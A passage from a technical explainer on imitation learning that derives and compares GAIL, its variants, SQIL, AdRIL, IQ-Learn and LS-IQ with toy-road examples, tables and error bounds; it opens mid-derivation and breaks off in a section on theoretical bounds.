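where D_KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of p log(p/q). If both occupancy measures are scaled to sum to 1, D_JS is 0 when they are equal and 2 log 2, about 1.39, when they do not overlap. (Many texts halve the sum, which makes the maximum 0.69.) GAIL minimises D_JS − λH(π), where λ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. Because the divergence has a maximum, a learner that visits a state missing from the recording pays a limited price for it.

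GAIL resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The policy takes the place of the image generator.

### The algorithm

Training starts with a policy network and a discriminator network, both with random weights. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, each had two hidden layers of 100 units. The algorithm then repeats three steps.

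1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program stores the state-action pairs. In most of the simulated robot tasks, each round used 50,000 of them.
2. The discriminator takes one gradient step that raises the average of log D over the new pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the demonstrated ones.
3. The program treats log D(s,a) as the cost of each step in the rollouts and estimates Q(s,a), the discounted cost from that step onwards. It then changes the policy's weights to make actions with low values of Q more probable.

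For the last step Ho and Ermon use trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the new action probabilities can move from the old ones, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies averaged over the states in the rollouts. Without this limit, one large step in a wrong direction could ruin the policy, because estimates of Q from a finite batch are noisy. The limit also helps because the discriminator has been fitted to the current policy's behaviour and is unreliable far from it. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in every task except one.

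### One round on the toy road

To follow a round by hand, leave out the gusts and let the discriminator see only whether the car is on the road or the shoulder. The expert is always on the road. The learner currently spends 80 per cent of its time there and 20 per cent on the shoulder. The best discriminator is then

$$D(\text{road})=\frac{0.8}{0.8+1}=0.444,\qquad D(\text{shoulder})=\frac{0.2}{0.2+0}=1,$$

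and the costs are log 0.444 = −0.81 and log 1 = 0. The average distribution m has 0.9 on the road and 0.1 on the shoulder, so the divergence is

$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.9}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1}+\log\frac{1}{0.9}\approx 0.15.$$

Each step on the road costs 0.81 less than a step on the shoulder, so reinforcement learning favours whatever brings the car back.

Suppose the policy step raises the learner's share of time on the road to 90 per cent. With the old discriminator, the average cost falls by 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, while the divergence falls by 0.078. The two changes are close for small policy steps because the old discriminator already maximises the objective, so a slight change in D has almost no effect on it.

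| Learner's time on the road | D on the road | Cost on the road | Cost on the shoulder | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.444 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 90% | 0.474 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 100% | 0.500 | −0.69 | Not determined | 0 |

The cost of being on the road changes as the learner improves, because it depends on how the current policy differs from the expert. Once the learner never leaves the road, neither its data nor the expert's includes the shoulder, so the discriminator's output there is arbitrary. Training a new policy from scratch against the fixed final discriminator could therefore produce a car that drives on the shoulder.

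### Where the environment is needed

The gradients of the two methods look similar:

$$\text{Cloning: } -\sum_{(s,a)\in D_{\text{demo}}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\qquad\quad \text{GAIL: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\big]$$

The gradients for behavioural cloning and GAIL both contain the gradient of log π(a|s), which can be computed from the network alone. In cloning, the states come from a fixed dataset, so they stay the same when the weights change. In GAIL, the states come from the learner's own behaviour, and each term is also multiplied by a factor Q that depends on what happens after the action. The discriminator also needs the learner's state-action pairs.

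The learner's occupancy measure cannot be calculated without the transition probabilities. For example, with the gusts restored, the learner's policy might be to steer straight on the road, and on the shoulder to steer left with probability 0.1 and straight otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the learner spends 8.3 per cent of its discounted time on the shoulder if it slips once in a hundred steps, and 47.6 per cent if it slips once in ten. The policy is the same in both cases, so the learner has to drive and count its visits to each state to find out which figure is right.

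The count also goes out of date when the policy changes. If an update raises the probability of steering left from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of time on the shoulder drops from 8.3 to 1.9 per cent, so the old rollouts overstate it by a factor of about four. GAIL therefore collects new rollouts in every round, although later off-policy versions reuse old ones.

An image generator avoids this problem because its output goes straight into the classifier, so the program can calculate how each weight affects the classifier's score. In GAIL, the environment determines which states the policy's actions lead to, so the policy receives only a reward, as Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. Ho and Ermon add that their learner must explore at random to find actions that bring it closer to the expert, whereas a DAgger learner can query the expert for them.

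### Rewards that depend on when an episode ends

The derivation assumes that episodes continue forever, but many tasks stop when a robot falls over or reaches its goal. Programs usually add no reward after that point, which is the same as giving a reward of zero at every later step. GAIL's reward, −log D, is never negative, so a longer episode can only add to the total. The alternative reward, log(1 − D), is never positive, so a learner can avoid further negative rewards by ending the episode early. This termination bias is present even if the discriminator has learned nothing.

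Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate it with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes back to state 1 once before finishing, so it takes four steps instead of two. Comparing how often each step occurs in the two sets of data, the best discriminator gives these rewards (in natural logarithms; the original paper uses base 10):

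| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of learner's steps | D | Reward, −log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1.10 |

The discriminator correctly gives no reward for the step back. With γ = 0.99, the detour still has a higher return than the expert's route (2.44 versus 1.78), because the learner collects the reward for "1 to 2" twice.

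Kostrikov and colleagues correct this by having the discriminator score the end of the episode too. They add an *absorbing state*, which an episode enters when it terminates and never leaves, to both the demonstrations and the learner's rollouts, and mark it with an extra input to the networks. The discriminator can then learn a reward for having finished. In the example, the expert reaches the absorbing state sooner and spends more discounted time there. If the discriminator compares discounted time, its reward for each step in the absorbing state is about 0.70. The expert's route then earns 70.0 in total, more than the detour's 69.0.

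The bias can be large enough to be mistaken for learning from demonstrations. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair, so the learner received the same positive reward at every step and used no demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the positive reward hindered learning. Given 600 human demonstrations, the learner failed completely without absorbing states but learned quickly with them.

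Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) confirmed the pattern in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In tasks where better policies survive longer, the always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives, but this advantage disappeared when they added an absorbing state. They conclude that without this correction, the bias accounts for much of the learning. Better policies also survive longer in four of GAIL's original test tasks (Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid), so good scores there are weaker evidence of imitation than they appear.

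### When the discriminator is too strong or too weak

A GAIL run may have only a few hundred demonstrated pairs, few enough for a neural network to memorise. A discriminator that has memorised them classifies everything else as learner data. D is then close to 1 wherever the learner goes, so good and bad actions both earn a reward close to zero. The discriminator can also confidently misclassify learner data as demonstrated data, which makes the reward too large. The reward is 0.69 at D = 0.5 and 6.9 at D = 0.001, and it grows without limit as D approaches zero. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe overconfidence early in training as common, and note that it can give poor transitions very large rewards and make the policy's updates unstable.

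Too little discriminator training can also cause problems. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial training to language models, warns that with only one discriminator update per policy update, the discriminator can fail to keep up with the policy. The reward is then noisy, and the policy can exploit its errors. The paper recommends several discriminator updates per policy update, stored examples from earlier rounds and a cap on the size of the reward.

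Researchers also regularise the discriminator itself. Kostrikov and colleagues use a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing too steeply between nearby inputs. Orsini and colleagues compared seven regularisers on ten tasks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques from supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty. On the four easiest tasks, good results needed no regulariser. Without a regulariser, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, so slow training can itself act as a regulariser.

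Early training can also make a good initial policy worse. Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning considerably. When Orsini and colleagues tried it, the policy usually got worse very quickly because the networks evaluating it still had random weights, and the final gain was very small in most tasks.

GAIL can produce a poor policy even when its training curves are stable. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) used GAIL to train a learner in a simulated version of Klask, a two-player table game in which players move magnetic pegs to hit a ball. They paused the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on learner data went above 75 per cent. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68 and its accuracy at 55 to 60 per cent, close to the values for guessing, which in theory it reaches when the learner matches the expert. But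 this learner mostly drifted to the centre of its side and played badly.

To find out what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took expert data and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator always rated positions nearer the ball as more expert-like, but its estimated probability that a pair came from the expert ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. The policy made no use of this faint signal. Sohm and colleagues do not treat the result as a basic limit of GAIL. They suspect that the discriminator relied only on the difference in speed, since the expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second while the learner could go up to 1.0. That explanation fits poorly with the discriminator's low accuracy, because the learner's final policy used its maximum speed on almost every step and should have been easy to recognise.

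### Other divergences and demonstrations without actions

Most variants of GAIL keep the loop and change how the discriminator's output becomes a reward. If ℓ is the logarithm of ρ_E/ρ_π, GAIL's reward is log(1 + e^ℓ). Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses ℓ itself, which corresponds to minimising D_KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E). This reward can be positive or negative, but AIRL still has termination bias because an untrained policy is easy to recognise, which makes early rewards mostly negative. FAIRL minimises the reverse divergence, D_KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π), with the reward −ℓe^ℓ. Wasserstein versions replace the classifier with a scoring function of limited steepness and compare its average on expert and learner data. The Wasserstein distance falls as two non-overlapping distributions move closer together, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum until they overlap.

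Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations from trained networks, and GAIL's with human demonstrations. They suggest that GAIL's bounded divergence helps because a learner may be unable to reproduce human behaviour exactly, and AIRL's divergence can penalise it infinitely for visiting a single state that the expert never visits. They had human data for only two tasks, both with a simulated hand. In those tasks the discriminator also overfitted more easily, and it worked better with fewer hidden units and lower learning rates.

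The discriminator can also be trained without the expert's actions. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, train it on pairs of successive states, (s, s′), so a learner could in principle use videos with no record of the controls. Their occupancy measure counts state transitions, so several policies can share the same one when different actions have the same effect. Torabi and colleagues accept this because the aim is to reproduce the expert's effect on the environment.

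### A search for better reward functions

The usual reward functions are derived from divergences, and the derivation assumes an optimal discriminator at every round. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, instead searched for a reward function that works well in training. They began with four known functions. In each of ten generations, a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received 20 pairs of functions with their scores and wrote a new function in code for each pair. The researchers then trained policies with each new function and scored it by the Wasserstein distance between the policies' rollouts and the demonstrations. The ten best functions went on to the next generation. The search took three hours and tested 200 candidates on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders.

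The winning function, which they call DAIL (Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning), is

$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,(\tanh \ell+1),$$

where σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ). It rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape.

| Reward function | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| AIRL | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| FAIRL | 0.27 | 0 | −14.8 |
| DAIL | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Chirra and colleagues found that most pairs the learner visited had values of ℓ between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that they associate with nearly random behaviour. At −2, GAIL's reward is still 18 per cent of its value at 0, while DAIL's is less than 1 per cent of its value at 0. They argue that DAIL's sharper drop removes noise from the reward, and report in support that its policies became more decisive during training, much like policies trained on the true reward. Two simpler S-shaped functions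 that cut off the tail less sharply also did worse.

On the game used for the search, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert by 20 per cent compared with GAIL and raised the normalised return by 12.5 per cent. It also transferred to tasks outside the search, clearly beating the four starting functions on two other small games. On five simulated robot tasks it had the best average, though its median was slightly below AIRL's. It kept its advantage over GAIL when Chirra and colleagues changed the reinforcement learning algorithm. AIRL's weak results on the games may have little to do with the quality of its signal, because episodes there vary in length and its mostly negative rewards encourage the learner to end them.

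DAIL does not correspond to a known divergence, so the theory gives no guarantee that it leads to the expert's occupancy measure. Its advantage also depends on the regulariser. Average scores over the three games, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert, were:

| Regulariser | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
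| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The search used the gradient penalty throughout, and GAIL without any regulariser matches the score DAIL gets with that penalty. Spectral normalisation, the best choice in Orsini and colleagues' robot tasks, is by far the worst for GAIL here. Changing the regulariser changes GAIL's score by as much as 0.53, while changing the reward function under the gradient penalty changes it by 0.12.

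## How SQIL uses fixed rewards instead of a classifier

GAIL's results depend heavily on how engineers train and regularise the discriminator. SQIL has no discriminator, and instead gives the expert's transitions a reward of 1 and the learner's a reward of 0 throughout training.

### Soft Q-learning and the replay buffer

SQIL builds on soft Q-learning, in which the policy follows directly from the Q values:

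$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}.$$

An action whose value is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. V(s), the soft value of a state, behaves like a smoothed maximum. Two actions worth 5 and 0 give a soft value of 5.01, and two actions worth 5 each give 5.69. The second figure is higher because soft Q-learning counts randomness as a benefit on top of the reward, like the entropy bonus in GAIL's objective. The *soft Q function* for a reward R is the one that satisfies the soft Bellman equation,

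$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],$$

so an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the state it leads to.

The program keeps transitions (s, a, s′) in a *replay buffer* and trains on random batches from it. For a set of transitions D that all carry the reward r, it changes the network's weights to lower the squared soft Bellman error,

$$\delta^2(D,r)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a,s')\in D}\Big(Q(s,a)-\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big)\Big)^2.$$

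This error does not depend on which policy chose the action, so the learner can keep training on its old transitions and on the expert's. Algorithms with this property are called off-policy.

### The algorithm

Reddy and colleagues change ordinary soft Q-learning in three ways. They fill the buffer with demonstrations at the start, replace the environment's reward with constants, and balance each batch between demonstrations and the agent's own experience.

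1. The program puts all demonstrated transitions into the buffer with a reward of 1 and never deletes them.
2. The learner takes an action drawn from its current policy, and the program adds the resulting transition with a reward of 0. When the buffer is full, old transitions of the learner's make way for new ones.
3. The program draws a batch, half from the demonstrations and half from the learner's transitions, and takes one gradient step to lower

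$$\delta^2(D_{\text{demo}},1)+\lambda\,\delta^2(D_{\text{samp}},0).$$

Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the loss stops falling. The weight λ is 1 by default, but Reddy and colleagues set it to 0.01 in a car-racing game and to one millionth in a spacecraft-landing game. With continuous actions, the sum inside V(s) has infinitely many terms, so they switched to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a separate policy network to approximate the formula above.

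The reward depends only on whether the expert or the learner made the transition, so the learner gets 0 for both a harmless detour and a collision. The learner can benefit from the reward at a demonstrated state without reaching that state, because the program replays the demonstrations from the buffer. This is useful in continuous environments, where the learner may never visit exactly the same state as the expert.

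### How constant rewards teach recovery

Suppose the toy-road demonstration contains only "road, straight", and the learner has driven both on the road and on the shoulder. When the learner drives straight on the road as often as the expert does, the same pair appears in both halves of the batch, labelled 1 in the expert's half and 0 in the learner's. The best fit to these labels is their average, one half. Shoulder transitions come only from the learner, so they are all labelled 0.

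This example leaves out the gusts, uses a discount factor of 0.9 and replaces the soft value with an ordinary maximum to keep the numbers simple. Staying on the road then has value x, where x = 0.5 + 0.9x.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the road | 0.5/(1 − 0.9) | 5 |
| Steer back from the shoulder | 0 + 0.9 × 5 | 4.5 |
| Remain on the shoulder one more step, then steer back | 0 + 0.9 × 4.5 | 4.05 |

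On the shoulder, steering back to the road has the highest value, although no demonstration showed a return. The learner gets the road's value from the demonstrations, and from its own transition from the shoulder to the road it learns that steering left leads there. Garg and colleagues tested a three-state problem of this kind with a single demonstration that never entered the bad state. SQIL earned the full reward of 100, while cloning averaged 54.

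The soft version weakens the preference for steering back to the road. If the car can go straight or right on the road and left or straight on the shoulder, with the same rewards as before, the soft values are 8.8 for the road and 8.4 for the shoulder. Most of each value is the bonus for randomness, since choosing between two equal actions for ever is worth 6.9 even with no reward. The advantage of steering left on the shoulder shrinks from 0.45 to 0.28, and the policy steers back only 57 per cent of the time. Engineers correct for this by dividing the Q values by a *temperature* below 1, which gives randomness less weight relative to reward. At a temperature of 0.1, the car steers back 99 per cent of the time. When testing on two simulated robots, Reddy and colleagues also removed the randomness from the trained policy.

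### SQIL as cloning with a penalty

Reddy and colleagues did not arrive at the rewards 1 and 0 only by intuition. They showed that SQIL is almost the same as behavioural cloning with one extra term. The derivation starts by writing the cloned policy in terms of Q. Since −log π(a|s) equals V(s) − Q(s,a), the cloning loss for a demonstrated episode is

$$\sum_{t}\big[V(s_t)-Q(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

This loss compares actions only within each demonstrated state, so adding 100 to every Q value in one state leaves the loss unchanged. The loss has no term for the shoulder, so the Q values there are arbitrary.

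Any Q function implies a reward, which the soft Bellman equation gives when solved for R:

$$R_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

In 2014, Bilal Piot and colleagues extended behavioural cloning with a penalty on the absolute size of these implied rewards, summed over every state and action. The penalty favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. It also takes the environment's transitions into account, because R_Q depends on the next state. Reddy and colleagues could not sum over every state in a continuous environment, so they estimated the penalty from the demonstrations and the learner's rollouts. They also squared the rewards to make the penalty smooth.

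Take one demonstrated step and write R for its implied reward, so that Q(s_t,a_t) = R + γV(s_{t+1}). With a penalty of weight ½, cloning and the penalty together come to

$$V(s_t)-Q(s_t,a_t)+\tfrac12R^2=\tfrac12(R-1)^2-\tfrac12+V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

The first term on the right is half the squared soft Bellman error with a reward of 1. Cloning raises the implied reward of a demonstrated action and the penalty lowers it, and the two balance at 1, which is the reward SQIL gives demonstrations. The learner's own transitions have only the penalty, so their target is 0, which is the reward SQIL gives them.

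The terms V(s_t) − γV(s_{t+1}) are left over. If γ is 1, they cancel along the episode except for the value of the first state and that of the last, which is zero because the episode has ended. If all demonstrations also begin in the same state s₀, the result, up to constant weights, is

$$\text{cloning with the penalty}=\text{SQIL's loss}+V(s_0).$$

SQIL drops the start-state term V(s₀). Reddy and colleagues expected it to perform like the method that keeps the term, but SQIL did clearly better when they moved the spacecraft's starting position, and they suspect that the term does harm. The equivalence between the two methods is also looser with a discount factor below 1, because the values of later states no longer cancel completely. Over 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, those values keep a combined weight of about 10, compared with 1 for the start state.

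Only the term λδ²(D_samp, 0) in the derivation needs rollouts. The recorded move "shoulder, left, road" ties the value of steering left on the shoulder to 0.9 times the value of the road, and "shoulder, straight, shoulder" ties the value of going straight there to 0.9 times the value of the shoulder. The buffer can hold the left move only after the learner has tried it at least once, even by chance. If the demonstration never left the road, the rest of the loss contains no value for the shoulder, however long the learner trains on that demonstration. When Reddy and colleagues removed the rollouts, the learner could no longer cope with unfamiliar starting positions.

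### The reward that fades as the learner improves

The learner's transitions always earn a reward of 0, even when they match the expert's. If the program sampled uniformly from a buffer of 1,000 demonstrated transitions and 99,000 expert-like ones from the learner, the average reward for doing what the expert did would be 0.01. Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations prevents this. Reddy and colleagues give a lower bound of 1/(1 + λ) on the average reward, which is one half for the default weight of λ = 1 and very close to 1 for the small weights they used in the racing and landing games.

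For a single state-action pair, the average label in the two halves of the batch is

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\lambda\,\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

with both occupancy measures scaled to sum to 1. The floor therefore applies to a learner that visits the pair no more often than the expert does. If the learner visits it three times as often, the average at λ = 1 falls to a quarter. For λ = 1 the formula is also 1 − D, where D is the best discriminator in GAIL. A sufficiently flexible Q network thus learns from much the same comparison as GAIL, without a separate classifier. For the toy road the two rewards compare as follows:

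| Learner's time on the road | GAIL's reward on the road | SQIL's average reward on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.50 |

In practice, ρ_π averages over every policy whose transitions are still in the buffer, so it lags behind the learner's current policy. This is an advantage over GAIL, because old visits to the shoulder keep its reward at 0 after the learner has stopped going there. But once the buffer drops those visits, the loss no longer constrains the shoulder's value.

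Reddy and colleagues report that the fading reward did no damage if they stopped training once the squared error had settled. Later researchers treat the need to stop early as a defect. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) ran SQIL on two simulated robots for 500,000 steps and saw its performance collapse. They blame SQIL's fixed labels, which amount to a discriminator that training never updates. The labels are indeed fixed, but the average reward still changes with the learner's behaviour.

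Garg and colleagues instead argue that the reward for a pair depends on which half of the batch it comes from, so the solution the updates aim at shifts with the sample and training has no unique point to converge to. On the toy road, even with a perfect learner, the same pair is labelled both 1 and 0, so no Q function can bring the average squared error below 0.25. Neither group isolated the cause of the collapse experimentally.

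### Does SQIL match the expert's occupancy measure?

The derivation of GAIL shows which distance between occupancy measures GAIL reduces. Reddy and colleagues wrote that they had not proved a comparable result for SQIL, even assuming unlimited demonstrations, and left it to future work.

A one-step example shows that the match is not exact in general. At a fork, the expert turns left in 90 per cent of episodes and right in 10 per cent, and each episode then ends. Let p be the learner's probability of turning left. With λ = 1, SQIL fits a value of 0.9/(0.9 + p) to the left turn and 0.1/(1.1 − p) to the right. At a temperature of 1, the soft policy for those values turns left with probability p only when p is about 0.6. The values are then 0.60 and 0.20, which are too close together for the soft policy to favour left as strongly as the expert does. At a temperature of 0.1, the learner turns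 left about 83 per cent of the time. More demonstrations would not change either figure, because the example already uses the expert's exact probabilities.

### AdRIL: labels that change between rounds

Swamy and colleagues proposed AdRIL (adversarial reward-moment imitation learning) as a fix. It treats imitation as a game in which one player picks a function of state and action that separates the learner from the expert as widely as possible, and the other picks a policy that closes the gap. The separating function has a formula, so AdRIL doesn't need a classifier network. In each round, the program subtracts an average over all earlier rollouts from the average over the demonstrations, and uses the result as the reward for reinforcement learning.

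If no state ever repeats exactly, the reward in round k is 1 on demonstrated transitions, proportional to −1/k on those from earlier rounds, and 0 elsewhere. Each penalty shrinks as the number of past rollouts grows, so their total stays the same. With a few discrete states, the reward is proportional to the expert's occupancy measure minus the learner's average one, so it is zero when the two match. On the toy road, a learner that has spent 80 per cent of its time on the road would get 0.2 there and −0.2 on the shoulder.

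Swamy and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within ε of solving the game, its expected return over H steps is at most 2εH below the expert's, for true rewards between −1 and 1. The proof does not show that a neural network will reach a small ε. They name SQIL among the methods that play this game or a related one, but say that it loses the guarantee because its labels are fixed. In their two robot tasks, AdRIL avoided SQIL's collapse but needed careful tuning of how often the labels change. They tried intervals from 1,250 to 50,000 and kept the shortest. Drawing half of each batch from the expert made training somewhat more stable on one robot, but they warn that it can impair learning considerably in other environments.

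### IQ-Learn: a Q function with a learned reward

Garg and colleagues keep SQIL's single Q network but let the reward vary. Their method, IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning), uses the fact that for a fixed policy each Q function corresponds to exactly one reward. They could therefore substitute R_Q for the reward in the maximum-entropy problem from which GAIL also starts. The best policy for a given Q is already known from the softmax formula, so the search over rewards and policies becomes a search over Q alone. In its most common form IQ-Learn maximises

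$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[R_Q-\frac{1}{4\alpha}R_Q^2\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)],$$

where α sets how weak the penalty on large rewards is. The objective raises the implied reward on demonstrated pairs and keeps the start-state term that SQIL drops.

Arenz and Neumann (2020) had taken a related approach in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*. They criticised adversarial methods because convergence could be proved only when each policy update is small, and they replaced adversarial training with a formulation that has stronger guarantees. Garg and colleagues prove that their objective is concave in Q and has a unique maximum, which minimises a statistical distance between the two occupancy measures minus an entropy bonus. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, exact averages and a Q function that can take any values.

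Garg and colleagues acknowledge that even this maximum may differ somewhat from the expert. At the fork, IQ-Learn turns left 78 per cent of the time with α = 0.5 and 88 per cent with α = 5. Its advantage over SQIL is that its target is known and unique. Its learned reward is also more informative. On the one-legged Hopper robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL.

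In practice, training on V(s₀) directly made the network overfit the start states. Garg and colleagues therefore replaced that term in the formula with the average of V(s) − γV(s′), which is equal in expectation, over a batch drawn half from the expert and half from the learner. The overfitting may also explain why cloning with the penalty did worse than SQIL, although no one has tested that explanation. On continuous tasks, Garg and colleagues also applied the penalty to the learner's transitions, which their theory did not cover.

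### LS-IQ: fixed rewards of 1 and −1

In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) found that this second change leads back to fixed rewards. When the penalty has weight c and applies equally to expert and learner, optimising IQ-Learn's objective is the same as minimising a squared soft Bellman error, apart from an entropy term that does not affect the update of Q. The rewards in this error are 1/c for the expert and −1/c for the learner, or 1 and −1 when c = 1. No value of c gives SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0.

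The missing start-state term accounts for the difference. Garg and colleagues show that (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] equals the learner's average implied reward plus its entropy. Adding this to SQIL's penalty on the learner's transitions gives

$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_Q^2]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_Q]=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(R_Q+1)^2\big]-\tfrac12,$$

so putting the term back, with the weight 1 − γ, moves the learner's target from 0 to −1. The average reward for a pair becomes (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π), which is twice SQIL's average minus 1.

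| Method | Reward on demonstrations | Reward on the learner's transitions | Average at a perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AdRIL | 1 | Proportional to −1/k for earlier rounds, 0 for new ones | 0 |
| IQ-Learn | Learned | Learned | 0 |
| LS-IQ (c = 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Al-Hafez and colleagues prove that these rewards minimise a bounded distance, the χ² divergence between the expert's distribution and an equal mixture of expert and learner. IQ-Learn's original penalty gives an unbounded χ² divergence. If the learner visits a state-action pair 100 times as often as the expert, the best reward under that penalty is −198 with α = 1, compared with −0.98 in LS-IQ. Bounded rewards also limit returns, to between −100 and 100 for γ = 0.99, and LS-IQ clips its Q targets to such limits to keep training stable. LS-IQ also corrects the policy update, because a penalty on the learner's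 transitions depends on the policy, so the softmax formula alone no longer gives the best response.

In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which policy is best, so moving from SQIL's rewards to LS-IQ's changes only the effective temperature. The constant does matter when episodes can end. SQIL gives the state after the end a value of zero, so it has the same bias towards survival as GAIL's usual reward. Reddy and colleagues saw no clear harm from this, even in the landing game, where success ends the episode. With rewards of 1 and −1, assuming a value of zero after the end would be worse. For a learner that otherwise matches the expert, being on the road would also be worth zero, so a car on the shoulder would gain nothing by steering back rather than crashing. LS-IQ therefore does not assume that absorbing states are worth zero, and Al-Hafez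 and colleagues report its largest gains over earlier methods in environments with such states.

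## How rollouts can reduce the demonstrations needed

The derivations of GAIL and SQIL show how a learner uses its rollouts, but not how many demonstrations the rollouts can replace. A demonstration shows which states the expert spends time in and which actions it takes there. Behavioural cloning has to learn from demonstrations what the expert would do in every state the learner may reach. An adversarial learner can find out what actions do by trying them, so it needs demonstrations only to show which states and actions to aim for.

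Suppose the shoulder of the toy road is a field with 1,000 positions. Cloning has to learn the right action in each position from the expert's data, either directly or by generalising. An adversarial learner can learn from one drive that the expert stays on the road, and from rollouts how to return from anywhere in the field. How many demonstrations this saves depends on whether the expert's goal is simpler to learn than its policy, and on how many rollouts it takes to learn the dynamics.

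### What known dynamics are worth

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) works out how small the loss can be in a task with S states, H steps and a reward of up to 1 per step. The learner has n demonstrated episodes and treats each state at each step as a separate case, without generalising between them.

Suppose a deterministic expert visits a state at a given step with probability p. Cloning can make an error there only if all n demonstrations miss that state at that step, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The state therefore adds at most p(1 − p)^n to the expected error rate at that step, and this is at most about 0.37/n for any p. Summing over the S states gives an error rate of order S/n per step, so the quadratic bound gives a loss of order SH²/n.

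Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no other method improves on this in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert while acting for n episodes. In a state that was never visited, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where its own actions lead.

The limit changes if the learner knows the transition probabilities. For this case they proposed an algorithm called MIMIC-MD, which copies the expert in every recorded state. In the other states it chooses actions that bring the learner's occupancy measure as close as possible to an estimate of the expert's. With known dynamics, a program can calculate how often the expert follows any path through recorded states, so it has to estimate only the remaining paths from data. For a deterministic expert the loss is at most of order

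$$\min\left\{\frac{S H^{3/2}}{n},\; H\sqrt{\frac{S}{n}}\right\}.$$

They also showed that no algorithm can do better than SH/n in the worst case, which left a factor of √H between the two results. They found no improvement from knowing the dynamics when the expert chooses at random among actions.

In the worst case, knowing the dynamics helps a learner more than querying the expert does. But the querying learner in this comparison acts for only n episodes. A learner that could run many more episodes could estimate the dynamics from its own rollouts and get much of the same benefit.

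### Two bounds that measure different errors

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compared cloning and GAIL in discounted tasks, where 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon. Their bounds on the loss are of order

$$\text{Cloning: }\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\qquad\qquad\text{GAIL: }\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_2}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here ε₁ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities in the expert's states, and ε₂ is the divergence between their occupancy measures. With γ = 0.99, the denominators contribute factors of 10,000 and 100.

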